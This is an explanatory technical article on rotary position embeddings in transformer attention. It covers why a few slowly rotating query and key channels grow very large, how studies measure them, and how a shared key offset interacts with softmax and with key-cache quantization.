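# Outlier channels in attention queries and keys under rotary position embeddings

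## How rotary position embeddings act on queries and keys

Rotary position embeddings encode word order by rotating the query and key vectors in attention. In most language models that use them, a few query and key coordinates are many times larger than the rest, mainly among those that rotate most slowly as position increases. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern at every layer of Google's Gemma 7B. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports it in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, among others, in queries and keys but not in values. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) links it to coordinates that rotate too slowly to complete a full turn within the model's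 context length. Researchers disagree about whether the large coordinates carry content, act as a position-dependent offset that steers attention, or do both.

### Attention scores and weights

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. These are lists of d numbers, whose coordinates are called channels. The configuration file for Meta's Llama-2-7B on Hugging Face lists a vector width of 4,096 and 32 heads per layer. The heads divide the width equally, so d = 4,096/32 = 128.

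To decide how much the token at position m should draw on the token at position n, the head takes the dot product of the first token's query with the second token's key:

s(m, n) = q_m · k_n / √d

The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

w(m, n) = exp(s(m, n)) / Σ_j exp(s(m, j))

The sum runs over the tokens up to and including position m, because a model generating text has no access to later ones. The queries and keys determine these weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

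The dot product of a query and a key sums one term per channel. If a channel is ten times its usual size in both, its term is a hundred times its usual size, so a few such channels can dominate a score that sums 128 terms.

A model generates text in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt, and afterwards it produces new tokens one at a time. It keeps the keys and values of past tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them. The stored keys are the key cache. Quantization shrinks this cache by rounding its numbers to fewer bits. Perplexity is a common measure of how much quantization degrades the model, and it is lower when the model assigns more probability to the tokens that actually come next.

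### The rotation

Nothing in the score so far depends on m or n except through the content of the two tokens. GPT-2 and other early models dealt with this at the input, where, as Raschka explains, they added a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, moved the operation into the attention heads. Their method groups the d channels of each query and key into d/2 rotary pairs and treats every pair as a point in a plane. At position m it turns pair i by the angle mθ_i, where

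θ_i = base^(−2i/d), for i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

The base is a fixed constant, 10,000 in the original design. With each token, pair 0 turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, and the last pair turns by roughly one ten-thousandth of a radian. Value vectors are usually not rotated.

The reason for rotating both vectors appears once the score is written pair by pair. Suppose that before rotation the query's pair i has length ‖q_i‖ and points at angle α_i, while the key's pair has length ‖k_i‖ and points at angle β_i. Rotation leaves the lengths alone and changes the angles to α_i + mθ_i and β_i + nθ_i. The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Writing φ_i for the initial angle α_i − β_i and adding up the pairs gives

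q_m · k_n = Σ_i ‖q_i‖ ‖k_i‖ cos(φ_i + (m − n)θ_i)

The expression depends on position only through the distance m − n. The tokens determine the lengths and initial angles, and the formula for θ_i, which training does not change, determines how fast each term changes with distance.

A pair can contribute at most ‖q_i‖ ‖k_i‖, whatever the angle between its query and key vectors. Barbero and colleagues used this bound to study which frequencies Gemma 7B relies on, averaging the length of each pair over many tokens. This is a sensible first measurement, but it gives only an upper limit, because a pair may be long in both query and key and still contribute almost nothing if the two vectors are nearly at right angles.

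Su and colleagues listed as an advantage of the method that the dependence between tokens decays as they move apart. The formula does not guarantee this, because each cosine oscillates. If the query and key are aligned in every pair, so that all the φ_i are zero, the sum is largest at distance zero and tends to shrink as the cosines move out of phase. Barbero and colleagues reproduced this decay with vectors whose entries were all ones, but found none when they drew queries and keys at random from a Gaussian distribution. They also proved that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key that makes the attention weight peak at exactly that distance. How a head's attention varies with distance therefore depends on the angles it has learned, and a head whose queries and keys keep a steady angle in some pair has a built-in preference for certain distances.

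Models differ in the share of channels they rotate. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (Khan, Gummadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Llama series and most of the Qwen series rotate all channels, Microsoft's Phi-2 rotates 40%, and GPT-NeoX, Pythia and the newer Qwen3-Next rotate 25%. In a partly rotated head, the number of rotated channels, r, replaces d in the formula for θ_i, and the remaining channels contribute an ordinary dot product that does not depend on distance. Some open models released in late 2026 also vary rotation by layer. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Meta's October model applies rotation only in layers with a limited attention window and uses no position encoding in its global layers. Marin's November base model does the same and rotates only half of each head's channels in the windowed layers. Most measurements of outlier channels come from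 older models that apply rotation in every layer.

### Two ways of storing a pair

The mathematics does not determine which two channels form a pair, and software follows two conventions. One pairs neighbors, so pair i occupies channels 2i and 2i + 1. The other splits the head in half and pairs channel i with channel i + d/2. EleutherAI, an open research group, published code for both in its 2021 introduction to the method. The GPT-NeoX version splits the head, and the Mesh Transformer JAX version pairs neighbors. Reordering the channels of queries and keys in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged, so neither layout is more expressive. Li (2026) points out in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that the learned weights must still match the rotation code.

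In the split layout, the two channels of a pair are separated by half the number of rotated channels, so a single large pair can appear in a plot as two separate bands. Microsoft's Phi-1, for example, rotates 32 of the 64 channels in each head, which makes 16 pairs. In Jonasson's map of the model, the largest magnitudes gather around pair 12 and appear as two stripes, one near channel 12 and the other near channel 28. Jin and colleagues likewise report two mirrored clusters, one in each half of the head. Their printed rotation formula pairs neighboring channels, but the mirrored clusters indicate that the models they plotted use the split layout.

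If a pair's vectors point almost along one axis of the plane, nearly all of their length sits in one channel, and only one band is visible instead of two. Models also differ in how they order channels, so Jonasson had to reorder the activations of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which stores the two channels of each pair next to each other, before comparing them with those of the other models.

### How far each pair turns

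Pair i completes a full turn after 2π/θ_i tokens, which equals 2π · base^(2i/d). A low-frequency pair is one for which this number is large. A partial-cycle pair meets a stricter condition: its full turn takes longer than the training context length L, so that during training the distance between two tokens never carries it all the way round. Solving for i, these are the pairs with

i > (d/2) · log_base(L / 2π)

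For Llama-2-7B, the base is 10,000 and L is 4,096, so the right-hand side is 45.03 and pairs 46 to 63 are partial-cycle pairs. Llama-3-8B has the same head size, but its base is 500,000 and its original context is 8,192 tokens. This lowers the right-hand side to 34.98, so the partial-cycle pairs run from 35 to 63.

| Pair | Llama-2-7B: tokens per turn | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Llama-3-8B: tokens per turn | Turns in 8,192 tokens |
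|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 | 6.3 | 1,304 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 | 4,443 | 1.8 |
| 34 | 838 | 4.9 | 6,695 | 1.2 |
| 35 | 968 | 4.2 | 8,219 | 0.997 |
| 45 | 4,080 | 1.004 | 63,900 | 0.13 |
| 46 | 4,712 | 0.87 | 78,400 | 0.10 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 0.075 | 2,560,000 | 0.003 |

These figures agree with the published counts. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, calculated that 92 of Llama 2's 128 channels go through a complete cycle in training and the other 36, or 18 pairs, do not. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE*, found 29 pairs that do not complete a cycle in Llama-3-8B. Both groups were interested in the threshold because, when a text runs past the training length, these pairs reach angles that did not occur in training.

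Liu and colleagues count the "last 36 dimensions" of Llama 2 in order of frequency. If neighboring channels are paired, these are channels 92 to 127, at the end of the head. In the split layout, the same 18 pairs occupy channels 46 to 63 and 110 to 127.

Raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 slows every pair except pair 0, and the doubled context only partly offsets this. The share of channels in partial-cycle pairs grows from 28% in Llama 2 to 45% in Llama 3. Pair 63, the slowest, turns by 27 degrees over Llama 2's full context but by little more than one degree over Llama 3's.

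The threshold is exact, but rotation speed changes gradually across it. Adjacent pairs in Llama 2 differ in speed by only about 15%. Llama 2's pair 45 completes a full turn with 16 tokens to spare, and Llama 3's pair 35 falls 27 tokens short. The number of pairs that fall short also depends on the length used. Jonasson uses the maximum length in a model's configuration as a stand-in for the training length, which may overstate it where developers extended the context late in training. In a layer with a limited attention window, distances never exceed the window, so more pairs fall short of a full turn. With Llama 2's frequencies and a window of 1,024 tokens, every pair from 36 upward would.

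Software usually rotates keys before caching them, so a pair's turn length also affects the stored values. In pair 0, the rotation shifts the pair's magnitude back and forth between its two channels every few tokens, while in pair 63 the split hardly changes. If the unrotated keys have a large entry with a consistent sign in a slow pair, that entry stays mostly in the same channel of the cached keys across many tokens, which matters for per-channel quantization.

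### What softmax ignores

Large scores do not by themselves produce strong attention, because softmax responds only to differences between scores. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies each exponential by exp(c), and the factor cancels:

exp(s_n + c) / Σ_j exp(s_j + c) = exp(c) exp(s_n) / (exp(c) Σ_j exp(s_j)) = exp(s_n) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive softmax weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Subtracting 35 from every score doesn't change these weights. The constant subtracted must be the same for every key compared with a given query, but it can differ between queries because each query has its own softmax.

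If all keys in a head shared a component, then without rotation a given query's product with that component would be the same for every token, and softmax would remove it, however large it was. With rotation, the product in pair i varies with distance as cos(φ_i + (m − n)θ_i). A slow pair's contribution is nearly the same for neighboring tokens, so it has almost no effect on their relative attention weights. Over the whole context, however, it can change by up to 47% of ‖q_i‖ ‖k_i‖ in Llama 2's pair 63, and by at most 2% in Llama 3's. Softmax does not remove this change, so a large partial-cycle pair can shift attention between near and distant tokens.

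The cancellation does not apply to a token whose key differs from the common component, because its score then differs from all the others. This is relevant to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much attention although they carry little information. The sink is usually the first token in the text.

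## Where the large channels appear and how they are measured

### A few channels in most heads

The large channels are easiest to see on a map of one layer, with heads along one axis and channels along the other. Jin and colleagues made such maps by giving language models a 64-word trigonometry problem and combining each channel's values over all the tokens. In Llama-2-7B, most of the map is dim, but a few bright stripes cross it at nearly the same channel numbers in every head. This is surprising because each head has its own learned matrices and computes its attention separately. However, channels with the same number have the same rotation speed in every head.

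The same channels stay large from token to token. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *QServe*, a system for running quantized models, found that keys tend to have fixed outlier channels in each head, about ten times larger than most other values. Deng, Fang and Dong (2026), in *MpFA*, plotted query and key magnitudes over the first 256 tokens for one head from layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and one from layer 20 of Qwen3-14B. The plots show ridges at fixed channels that continue across many tokens.

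Jonasson counted outlier rotary pairs in keys. In Llama-2-7B, 1,242 of 65,536 pairs pass the lowest of three thresholds, or about 1.2 per head. Phi-1 has 634 in 768 heads. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 40 distinct outliers in 27 layers. Its raw count is 640 because all 16 heads in a layer use the same rotary key, so each outlier is counted 16 times.

Other studies agree with Jin and colleagues that value vectors lack the pattern. Barbero and colleagues found no preference for particular pairs in Gemma 7B's values, and Lin and colleagues found no significant outliers. In the heads that Deng and colleagues studied, values vary about as much between tokens as between channels.

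Large channels are less regular in queries than in keys. *HiFA4* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for 4-bit attention, maps the first layer of Qwen3-8B and shows a stripe in the keys at channel 51 in all 32 heads. The large query channels in that layer are sparse and differ from head to head. Qwen3-8B has only eight key heads, each shared by four query heads, so only eight of the 32 stripes are distinct.

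Dong and colleagues also tested whether the large channels depend on the prompt. For each of eight prompts, ranging from code to narrative text, they listed the 5% of first-layer channels with the largest magnitudes, and compared the lists in pairs. The average overlap (shared channels divided by all channels on either list) ranged from 0.68 in Gemma 2-9B to 0.89 in Mistral-7B, compared with about 0.03 for random lists. At an overlap of 0.68, two lists share about 81% of their channels, and some of the remaining differences may come from ordinary channels near the cutoff.

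The pattern is already visible in the first layer. Jin and colleagues saved their vectors after rotation, but saw no significant difference from the unrotated ones in any layer. This is expected from the geometry for slow pairs and a short prompt. Over 100 tokens, even Llama 2's fastest partial-cycle pair, pair 46, turns by less than 8 degrees, so little of its length moves from one channel to the other. Longer texts and faster pairs would show more blurring between channels. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a review, gives this blurring as the reason one method quantizes keys before rotating them.

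### Massive activations in the residual stream

Outlier channels in queries and keys are easy to confuse with massive activations, which occur in the residual stream. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its output. Massive activations are enormous entries in this vector for a few tokens, often including the first, whereas an outlier channel of a key is large on most tokens. The two also differ in depth. Jin and colleagues note that massive activations become pronounced only in later layers.

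The residual stream also has some channels that are large across most tokens, and these look more like the outliers in keys. However, each head's query and key matrices mix all the residual channels, so a large residual channel does not correspond to any particular query or key channel in a head.

### Low frequencies or high ones

Jin and colleagues place the large values at low frequencies in their main text, while parts of their appendix describe the bright bands in Llama, LLaVA and Qwen2.5-7B as high-frequency. They do not list channel numbers, but those reported in other studies support the low-frequency account.

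*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) identifies pair 51 as the dominant pair in Qwen3-8B's first layer, where pairs are numbered 0 to 63. This pair occupies channels 51 and 115, which matches the stripe that Dong and colleagues found. It turns only 0.54 radians (31 degrees) over 32,768 tokens and would need about 380,000 tokens for a full turn. *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) highlights channels 26 and 58 in a head of Qwen2.5-0.5B. These are 32 apart in a 64-channel head, so in the split layout they form pair 26, near the slow end of the range from 0 to 31.

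In Llama-2-7B, Jonasson found that partial-cycle pairs, which make up 28% of all pairs, contain 95% of the outliers at the lowest threshold and all of them at the two higher ones. Barbero and colleagues, who used a different measure, report a preference for low frequencies in both Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The split layout may explain the confusion because, as *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) warns, it does not order channels by frequency. In a head of 128 channels, channel 63 belongs to the slowest pair and the adjacent channel 64 belongs to the fastest.

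Some large pairs rotate quickly. Barbero and colleagues found noticeable use of high frequencies in Gemma 7B's first and last layers. In the first layer, they traced it mainly to heads 5 and 8, which attend by position. In Phi-1, pair 0, the fastest, is also large in some heads. Jonasson found that pair 21 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite completes full turns and is nearly as large as the outliers.

### Four measures of size

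Jin and colleagues score every channel of every head separately. If x(s, h, c) is the entry of the query or key for token s, head h and channel c, the channel's size over the sequence is

M(h, c) = √(Σ_s x(s, h, c)²)

It counts as a massive value if

M(h, c) > 5 · (1/d) Σ_c′ M(h, c′)

that is, if it exceeds five times the average for its head. They chose the factor of five empirically. Because the average includes the large channels, the test becomes stricter as their number grows. In a head of 128 channels that are otherwise alike, a single large channel must be 5.2 times the size of the others to pass, and ten equally large channels must each be 7.6 times that size. No more than 25 can ever pass.

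Squaring removes the sign, so a channel that stays at 10 gets the same score as one that jumps between 10 and −10. The score also depends on the direction of a rotary pair in its plane. Suppose ordinary channels have size 1 and a pair has length 6. If the pair lies along one axis, one of its channels has size 6 and passes the threshold. If it lies diagonally, both channels have size about 4.2 and neither passes.

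The mean length of a pair, which Barbero and colleagues use, avoids the problem of direction. For pair i of the keys, it is

(1/S) Σ_s ‖k_i(s)‖

over the S tokens. The layer-by-layer plots for Gemma 7B also average over ten Shakespeare quotations and over the 16 heads in a layer, which can hide a pair that is large in only one head. A length of 16 in one head and 1 in the other fifteen averages to 1.9. Separate plots of the first layer's heads show narrow bands of high norm, especially at the lower frequencies.

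Jonasson reverses the order of the two operations, averaging the unrotated vectors first and then taking the length:

‖(1/S) Σ_s k_i(s)‖

For a single head, this measure equals the mean length if all the vectors point in the same direction and approaches zero if they cancel, so it detects only the part of a pair that tokens share. The two measures should agree well where vectors cluster tightly, and *TriAttention* (2026) reports such clustering around nonzero centers in the vast majority of Qwen3-8B's heads. Jonasson acknowledges that the mean misses individual tokens that deviate strongly from it, which are often attention sinks. The outlier thresholds are fixed lengths of 6, 9 and 12, so counts from different models also reflect differences in overall scale.

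Dong and colleagues use a ratio for the keys of a whole layer:

ρ_K = max|K| / P99(|K|)

P99 is the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of the magnitudes do not exceed. The reported values are for each model's highest layer. The ratio is meant to help decide whether rescaling a model's keys before 4-bit rounding is worthwhile. It contains no information about channels or frequencies, and a single extreme entry can determine it.

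The table shows the four measures for constructed heads with 128 channels and 1,000 tokens. Apart from the large entries in the first column, every entry is randomly 1 or −1. The percentile is computed over all entries in the head.

| Large entries | Norm over the sequence, relative to the head's average | Mean length of the pair | Length of the mean pair vector | Maximum over 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
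| One channel is 10 on every token | 9.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| Both channels of a pair are 10 on every token | 8.8 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 1 |
| One channel is 10 or −10 at random | 9.3 | 10.0 | about 0.3 | 10 |
| One channel is 200 on a single token | 6.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 200 |

For a channel pair with only ordinary entries, the mean length is 1.4 and the length of the mean vector about 0.04. The head with one extreme token has no outlier channel in the usual sense, but it passes the threshold of five and has by far the highest ratio of maximum to percentile. The head with two constant large channels has the lowest possible ratio.

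All four measures describe size, which sets only an upper limit on how much a pair can add to the attention score. Size in the keys alone is also partly arbitrary, because dividing a pair's values by ten in every key and multiplying them by ten in every query leaves the scores unchanged.

Liang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *Block-GTQ*, account for both the query and the key by averaging their mean squared lengths in each pair. Their score is still based on a sum, whereas attention depends on a product. A pair with length 0.1 in the query and 10 in the key scores about 50, although it can contribute at most 1 to the dot product. *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* estimates each channel's contribution to the attention score, because neither the query magnitude nor the key magnitude measures it directly. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B head, a few channels still dominate, including 26 and 58.

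### Why Qwen3 scores higher than Llama

Dong and colleagues obtained ratios of 14.15 for Qwen3-8B, 8.11 for Gemma 2-9B, 4.78 for Llama 3.1-8B, 3.69 for Phi-4B and 3.56 for Mistral-7B. They describe Llama's outliers as too diffuse for rescaling to help. Jin and colleagues found concentrated massive values in every model with rotary embeddings they examined, including Llama 3 and Mistral-7B. Plots from Deng and colleagues also show clear ridges in Llama-3.1-8B.

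The choice of percentile can explain much of this disagreement. In a head of 128 channels, one channel that is large on every token makes up 0.8% of the entries. Two such channels make up 1.6%, which puts the 99th percentile among the outliers and lowers the ratio. If the percentile is taken over all heads in a layer, this happens once 64% of the heads have two large channels. If it is taken over the largest value of each channel in one head, it falls between the second- and third-largest of 128 numbers. Dong and colleagues do not specify how they combined heads, tokens and channels, so a low ratio is weak evidence that a model lacks outlier channels.

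The ratio works best in Qwen3-8B's first layer because the keys there have one isolated stripe, which Dong and colleagues trace to a learned weight. The maximum in that layer is 220.8 and the 99th percentile is 16.9. The ratio is only 1.3 to 1.7 in layers 1 to 4 and about 1.8 in the remaining layers, well below the peak for any of the other four models. These layers are still far from uniform. For example, Liang and colleagues found that the pair scores in one key head in layer 10 span orders of magnitude.

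Even for one outlier in one layer, the numbers depend on how the measurement combines tokens and prompts. Dong and colleagues report a magnitude of about 155 for channel 51 on a single token, a maximum of 104.5 over 64 tokens in one head, and an aggregate of 220.8 over 1,024 calibration samples. The ratio for the first layer is 13.1 in their layer-by-layer results and 14.15 in their comparison of models. Ranking models by this measure is therefore more useful for choosing a quantization setting than for comparing how strongly each model shows the pattern.

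### Which models show the pattern

Jin and colleagues report concentrated massive values in Llama 2 and 3, Qwen 2 and 2.5, Gemma 1 and 2, Phi-3, Falcon3, Mistral-v0.3 and GPT-NeoX, and none in the models without rotary embeddings that they examined. They classify each model by whether its maps show large values in consistent regions, so their list can't be used to compare how strong the effect is across models.

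Liang and colleagues compare the pairs less directly but more quantitatively. Their method divides a fixed number of bits among the rotary pairs of each key according to the pairs' scores. A pair gets one more bit than another roughly when its score is four times as high, which means it is twice as long. Pairs of similar size would all get the same number of bits, but the allocations were uneven in all ten configurations tested, which include Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. With an average of 3 bits, uneven allocation reduced the error in attention scores by 33% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 79% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which suggests that the contrast between pairs varies considerably between models. However, a factor of two in length is much less than the fivefold excess that Jin and colleagues require, so uneven allocation alone does not establish that a model has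 massive values.

Jin and colleagues also found the pattern in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, which combine a language model with an image encoder. Qwen2-VL encodes time, height and width in separate parts of the rotation. Its language model shows the usual stripes, and its image encoder a somewhat different arrangement of large values.

The connection between outliers and rotation speed is easier to see in video generators. *RotateAttention* (2026) examined models in which separate segments of each head encode frame, height and width, with a range of frequencies in each segment. Typically, one half of a segment contains nearly all of its outliers, and the other half is smooth. Queries and keys have nearly equal outliers in the same channels, unlike in Qwen3-8B's first layer. *RotateAttention* attributes the large values to low-frequency pairs, and the observed positions are consistent with the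 pattern in language models. However, low-frequency pairs rotate through smaller angles over a long sequence, not wider ones as the paper's explanation assumes.

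## The part of each key that is the same for every token

A channel that is large on most tokens may vary from token to token, which would help a head tell tokens apart, or it may stay close to one value throughout the text. Magnitude alone does not distinguish these cases, but they affect attention very differently, because adding the same amount to all of a query's scores leaves the softmax output unchanged.

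Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) described the second case in *SageAttention*, a method for computing attention in 8-bit arithmetic. They plotted keys from an image generator and a video generator and found that the outlier channels hardly varied between tokens. They concluded that each key is "a large bias shared by all tokens, plus a small token-wise signal". In *SageAttention2*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported the same similarity between tokens in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1. Both observations come from plots of sampled vectors, but other groups have since measured the effect head by head.

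### Tight clusters away from the origin

Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, ran Wikipedia text through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and, as a check, through OLMo-7B and Gemma-7B. In each head, they measured the cosine of the angle between pairs of key and query vectors before rotation. Averaged over layers and heads, the cosine was generally close to 1 between two keys or two queries, and slightly negative between a key and a query. The keys of a head therefore form a tight cluster some way from the origin, and the queries form another cluster in a different direction.

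Wertheimer and colleagues found that most query-key products are negative, and a key can receive the most attention simply because its product is closer to zero than the rest. People usually picture keys and queries scattered around the origin, with a query pointing toward the key it attends to. Softmax gives the same attention weights in both arrangements if the differences between the products are the same.

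Averages of cosines describe pairs of vectors, so Wertheimer and colleagues also examined each cluster as a whole. Stack the keys of n tokens into a matrix with n rows and d columns. Singular value decomposition finds the direction that accounts for the most squared length in the rows, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. If the singular values are σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ σ_d, the share of the first direction is

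r_1 = σ_1² / Σ_i σ_i²

This share is 1/d if the keys spread evenly in all directions and 1 if every key is a multiple of a single vector, which makes the matrix rank one. The calculation measures lengths from the origin, so a cluster's displacement from the origin counts toward the total. In Llama 3, r_1 averages more than 75%, and individual heads range from about 50% to nearly 100%. A long, thin cloud passing through the origin could also produce a high r_1, but the cosines near 1 rule that out.

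Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, calculated the same share for heads that attend to a token at a fixed distance, such as the previous token. On a map of attention weights, this pattern appears as a diagonal line, or slash. The selected heads gave at least 10% of their attention, on average, to the token at some fixed distance between 0 and 4. In Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average r_1 over these heads exceeds 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both. The averages over all heads are lower. Vector lengths in the selected heads also vary little, by at most 12% relative to their mean.

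Cheng and colleagues traced this near rank-one structure to its source in the first layer. In Qwen2.5, they attribute it to unusually large values in the learned bias vectors that the model adds to every query and key. Gemma and Llama 3 have no such biases, but their token embeddings all have a similar component along certain directions, and the query and key matrices amplify this component. The effect is stronger in Gemma than in Llama 3. Neither the inputs nor the weight matrices are close to rank one by themselves.

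### Two terms in the score

Let μ be the mean of a head's unrotated keys over many tokens, and write the key of token j as

k_j = μ + δ_j

The vector μ is the shared offset, and the deviation δ_j is what sets token j apart. Over the n tokens that define the mean, the deviations sum to zero, and the total squared length divides exactly into two parts:

Σ_j ‖k_j‖² = n‖μ‖² + Σ_j ‖δ_j‖²

The shared offset's part of this total is at most r_1, because the first singular direction captures at least as much squared length as the direction of μ does. Wertheimer and colleagues' figure for Llama 3 is therefore an upper limit on the shared part. The deviations account for everything outside the first direction and any variation along it.

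Now let R_t be the rotation that turns each pair i by the angle tθ_i. Leaving out the division by √d, the score between the query at position m and the key at position j is

q_m · R_(j−m) k_j = q_m · R_(j−m) μ + q_m · R_(j−m) δ_j

Written pair by pair, the first term on the right is

Σ_i ‖q_i‖ ‖μ_i‖ cos(φ_i + (m − j)θ_i)

where φ_i is the initial angle between the query and the shared offset in pair i. This term depends on the query and on the distance m − j. The content of token j does not enter it, so if two tokens traded places, each would take over the other's shared term. Only the second term can distinguish tokens by content.

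Without rotation, the first term is simply q_m · μ, which softmax cancels.

Queries have a shared part too. Writing q_m as a mean q̄ plus a deviation ε_m splits the score into four parts. *SageAttention2* uses a similar expansion, averaging over a block of neighboring queries, to identify the parts it can leave out of the calculation. The table shows what each part does.

| Vectors multiplied | Without rotation | With rotation |
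|---|---|---|
| q̄ and μ | Equal for all keys, so softmax removes it | A fixed curve over distance |
| ε_m and μ | Equal for all keys, so softmax removes it | A curve over distance that changes with the query |
| q̄ and δ_j | Raises or lowers token j for every query | The same, with an effect that varies with distance |
| ε_m and δ_j | Matches the query to token j | The same, with an effect that varies with distance |

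Softmax normalizes over the keys separately for each query, so it can remove a component shared by all keys but not one shared by all queries. A large constant channel in the queries increases the influence of the matching key channel for every query in the head.

### A worked example with two tokens

This example uses only pair 63 of Llama-2-7B, the slowest pair, which turns by about 0.000115 radians per token. It again omits the division by √d. The shared offset is μ = (10, 0). Token A deviates from it by (0.5, 0) and token B by (−0.5, 0), so their keys are (10.5, 0) and (9.5, 0). The query is (2, 0), which favors A.

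Without rotation, the scores are 21 for A and 19 for B, and the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The shared offset adds 20 to each score. The deviations alone would give scores of 1 and −1 and exactly the same weights.

| Distance from the query | Shared term, A | Shared term, B | Deviation term, A | Deviation term, B | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 20 | 20 | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
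| A at 20 tokens, B at 10 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.88 |
| A at 4,000 tokens, B at 10 | 17.90 | 20.00 | 0.90 | −1.00 | 0.45 |
| A at 10 tokens, B at 4,000 | 20.00 | 17.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.98 |
| A at 4,000 tokens, B at 3,990 | 17.90 | 17.91 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.86 |

At short distances, rotation changes the shared terms by less than 0.0001, so the result is the same as before. When A lies 4,000 tokens back, the pair has turned by 0.46 radians (26 degrees) and A's shared term has dropped by 2.10. This drop exceeds the 1.90 lead of A's deviation term, so B gets the larger weight even though its content suits the query less. If the tokens swap positions, B's shared term drops by 2.10 instead, which favors A. When both tokens are far away but close to each other, the shared terms nearly cancel again, so the larger weight depends on content, even though the deviations are only a twentieth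 the size of the shared offset.

### The mean after rotation

The shared offset μ is a mean of the keys before rotation, whereas *SageAttention* averages them after rotation. Subtracting a fixed vector from all the rotated keys leaves the attention weights unchanged, so compression can safely include this step. But subtracting μ before rotation removes the distance-dependent term, which would raise A's weight from 0.45 to 0.87 in the example with A at 4,000 tokens and B at 10.

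The two means also differ in content. If all keys have the component μ_i in pair i, the mean of the rotated keys over N consecutive positions has the length

‖μ_i‖ · |sin(Nθ_i/2) / (N sin(θ_i/2))|

Averaging the rotated keys over Llama 2's full context of 4,096 tokens preserves 99% of the shared offset in pair 63, 91% in pair 55 and 15% in pair 46, the fastest pair that does not complete a full rotation within the context. It preserves 5% in pair 32 and less than 0.1% in pair 0. A large shared offset in a fast pair therefore nearly disappears from the average, although every key contains it. Most of the offset that remains is in the slowest pairs, where the outlier channels are concentrated.

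Wertheimer and colleagues proved that, for a matrix of exactly rank one whose row lengths change smoothly enough, rotation over an ever longer text divides the first singular value, σ_1, by a factor between √2 and √d. The factor is √2 if the shared direction lies within one rotary pair and √d if it spreads evenly over all pairs. A cluster whose displacement comes from a few large pairs therefore keeps more of its shape. The theorem describes the limit in which every pair has turned many times, but Llama 3's slowest pairs barely turn within its training length, and the measured decline in σ_1 over that range is limited.

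Du, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *BitDecoding-FP4*, had to allow for this dependence on position when they estimated a fixed mean of rotated keys for each head of Qwen3-4B. They took eight one-sentence requests, let the model continue each one, and repeated the resulting text until it filled a window of 131,071 tokens. When they used eight other requests instead, the divergence between the compressed model's predictions and the original's was nearly the same on a retrieval test and 1.7% higher on mathematics problems. Means from much larger collections of text increased the divergence by 5% to 21%. The shared part therefore depends mostly on the model, but also somewhat on the text used to estimate it.

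### How much the deviations contribute

*TriAttention* measures how tightly vectors cluster by R, the length of the mean vector divided by the vectors' average length, which is at most 1. In Qwen3-8B, R averages between 0.977 and 0.980 on mathematics, code and chat. The main text reports that about 90% of heads exceed 0.95, but a table in the appendix gives 84.7%. At an R of 0.98, the shared part holds at most R², or 96%, of the squared length. That limit is well above the figure Wertheimer and colleagues give for Llama 3, but they used all 128 channels, whereas *TriAttention* concentrates on the rotary pairs that contribute most to each head's scores.

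Despite their size, the means alone do not predict attention scores closely in most heads. *TriAttention* replaced every query with the mean query and every key with the mean key, which leaves only the fixed curve over distance in the first row of the table of four parts. For each query in a text of about 10,000 tokens, it then compared this curve with the actual scores at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The correlation, averaged over queries, exceeds 0.5 in 53.5% of Qwen3-8B's heads, 0.7 in 13.0% and 0.9 in only 0.8%. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about half of the variance, so in most heads the fixed curve leaves more than half of the variation in scores unexplained. Some of the remainder arises because queries weight the shared offset differently, and the rest involves the deviations.

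The fixed curve does better in the heads that Cheng and colleagues selected. When they replaced real text with random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of their usual attention at the preferred distance, and many kept all of it. Leaving six of the fastest 21 pairs unrotated weakened the slash pattern most, and doing the same to six of the slowest 22 weakened it least, so the relevant part of the shared offset is not in the slow pairs. A shared offset can therefore also steer attention through fast pairs, and an outlier channel in a slow pair is only one form of such an offset.

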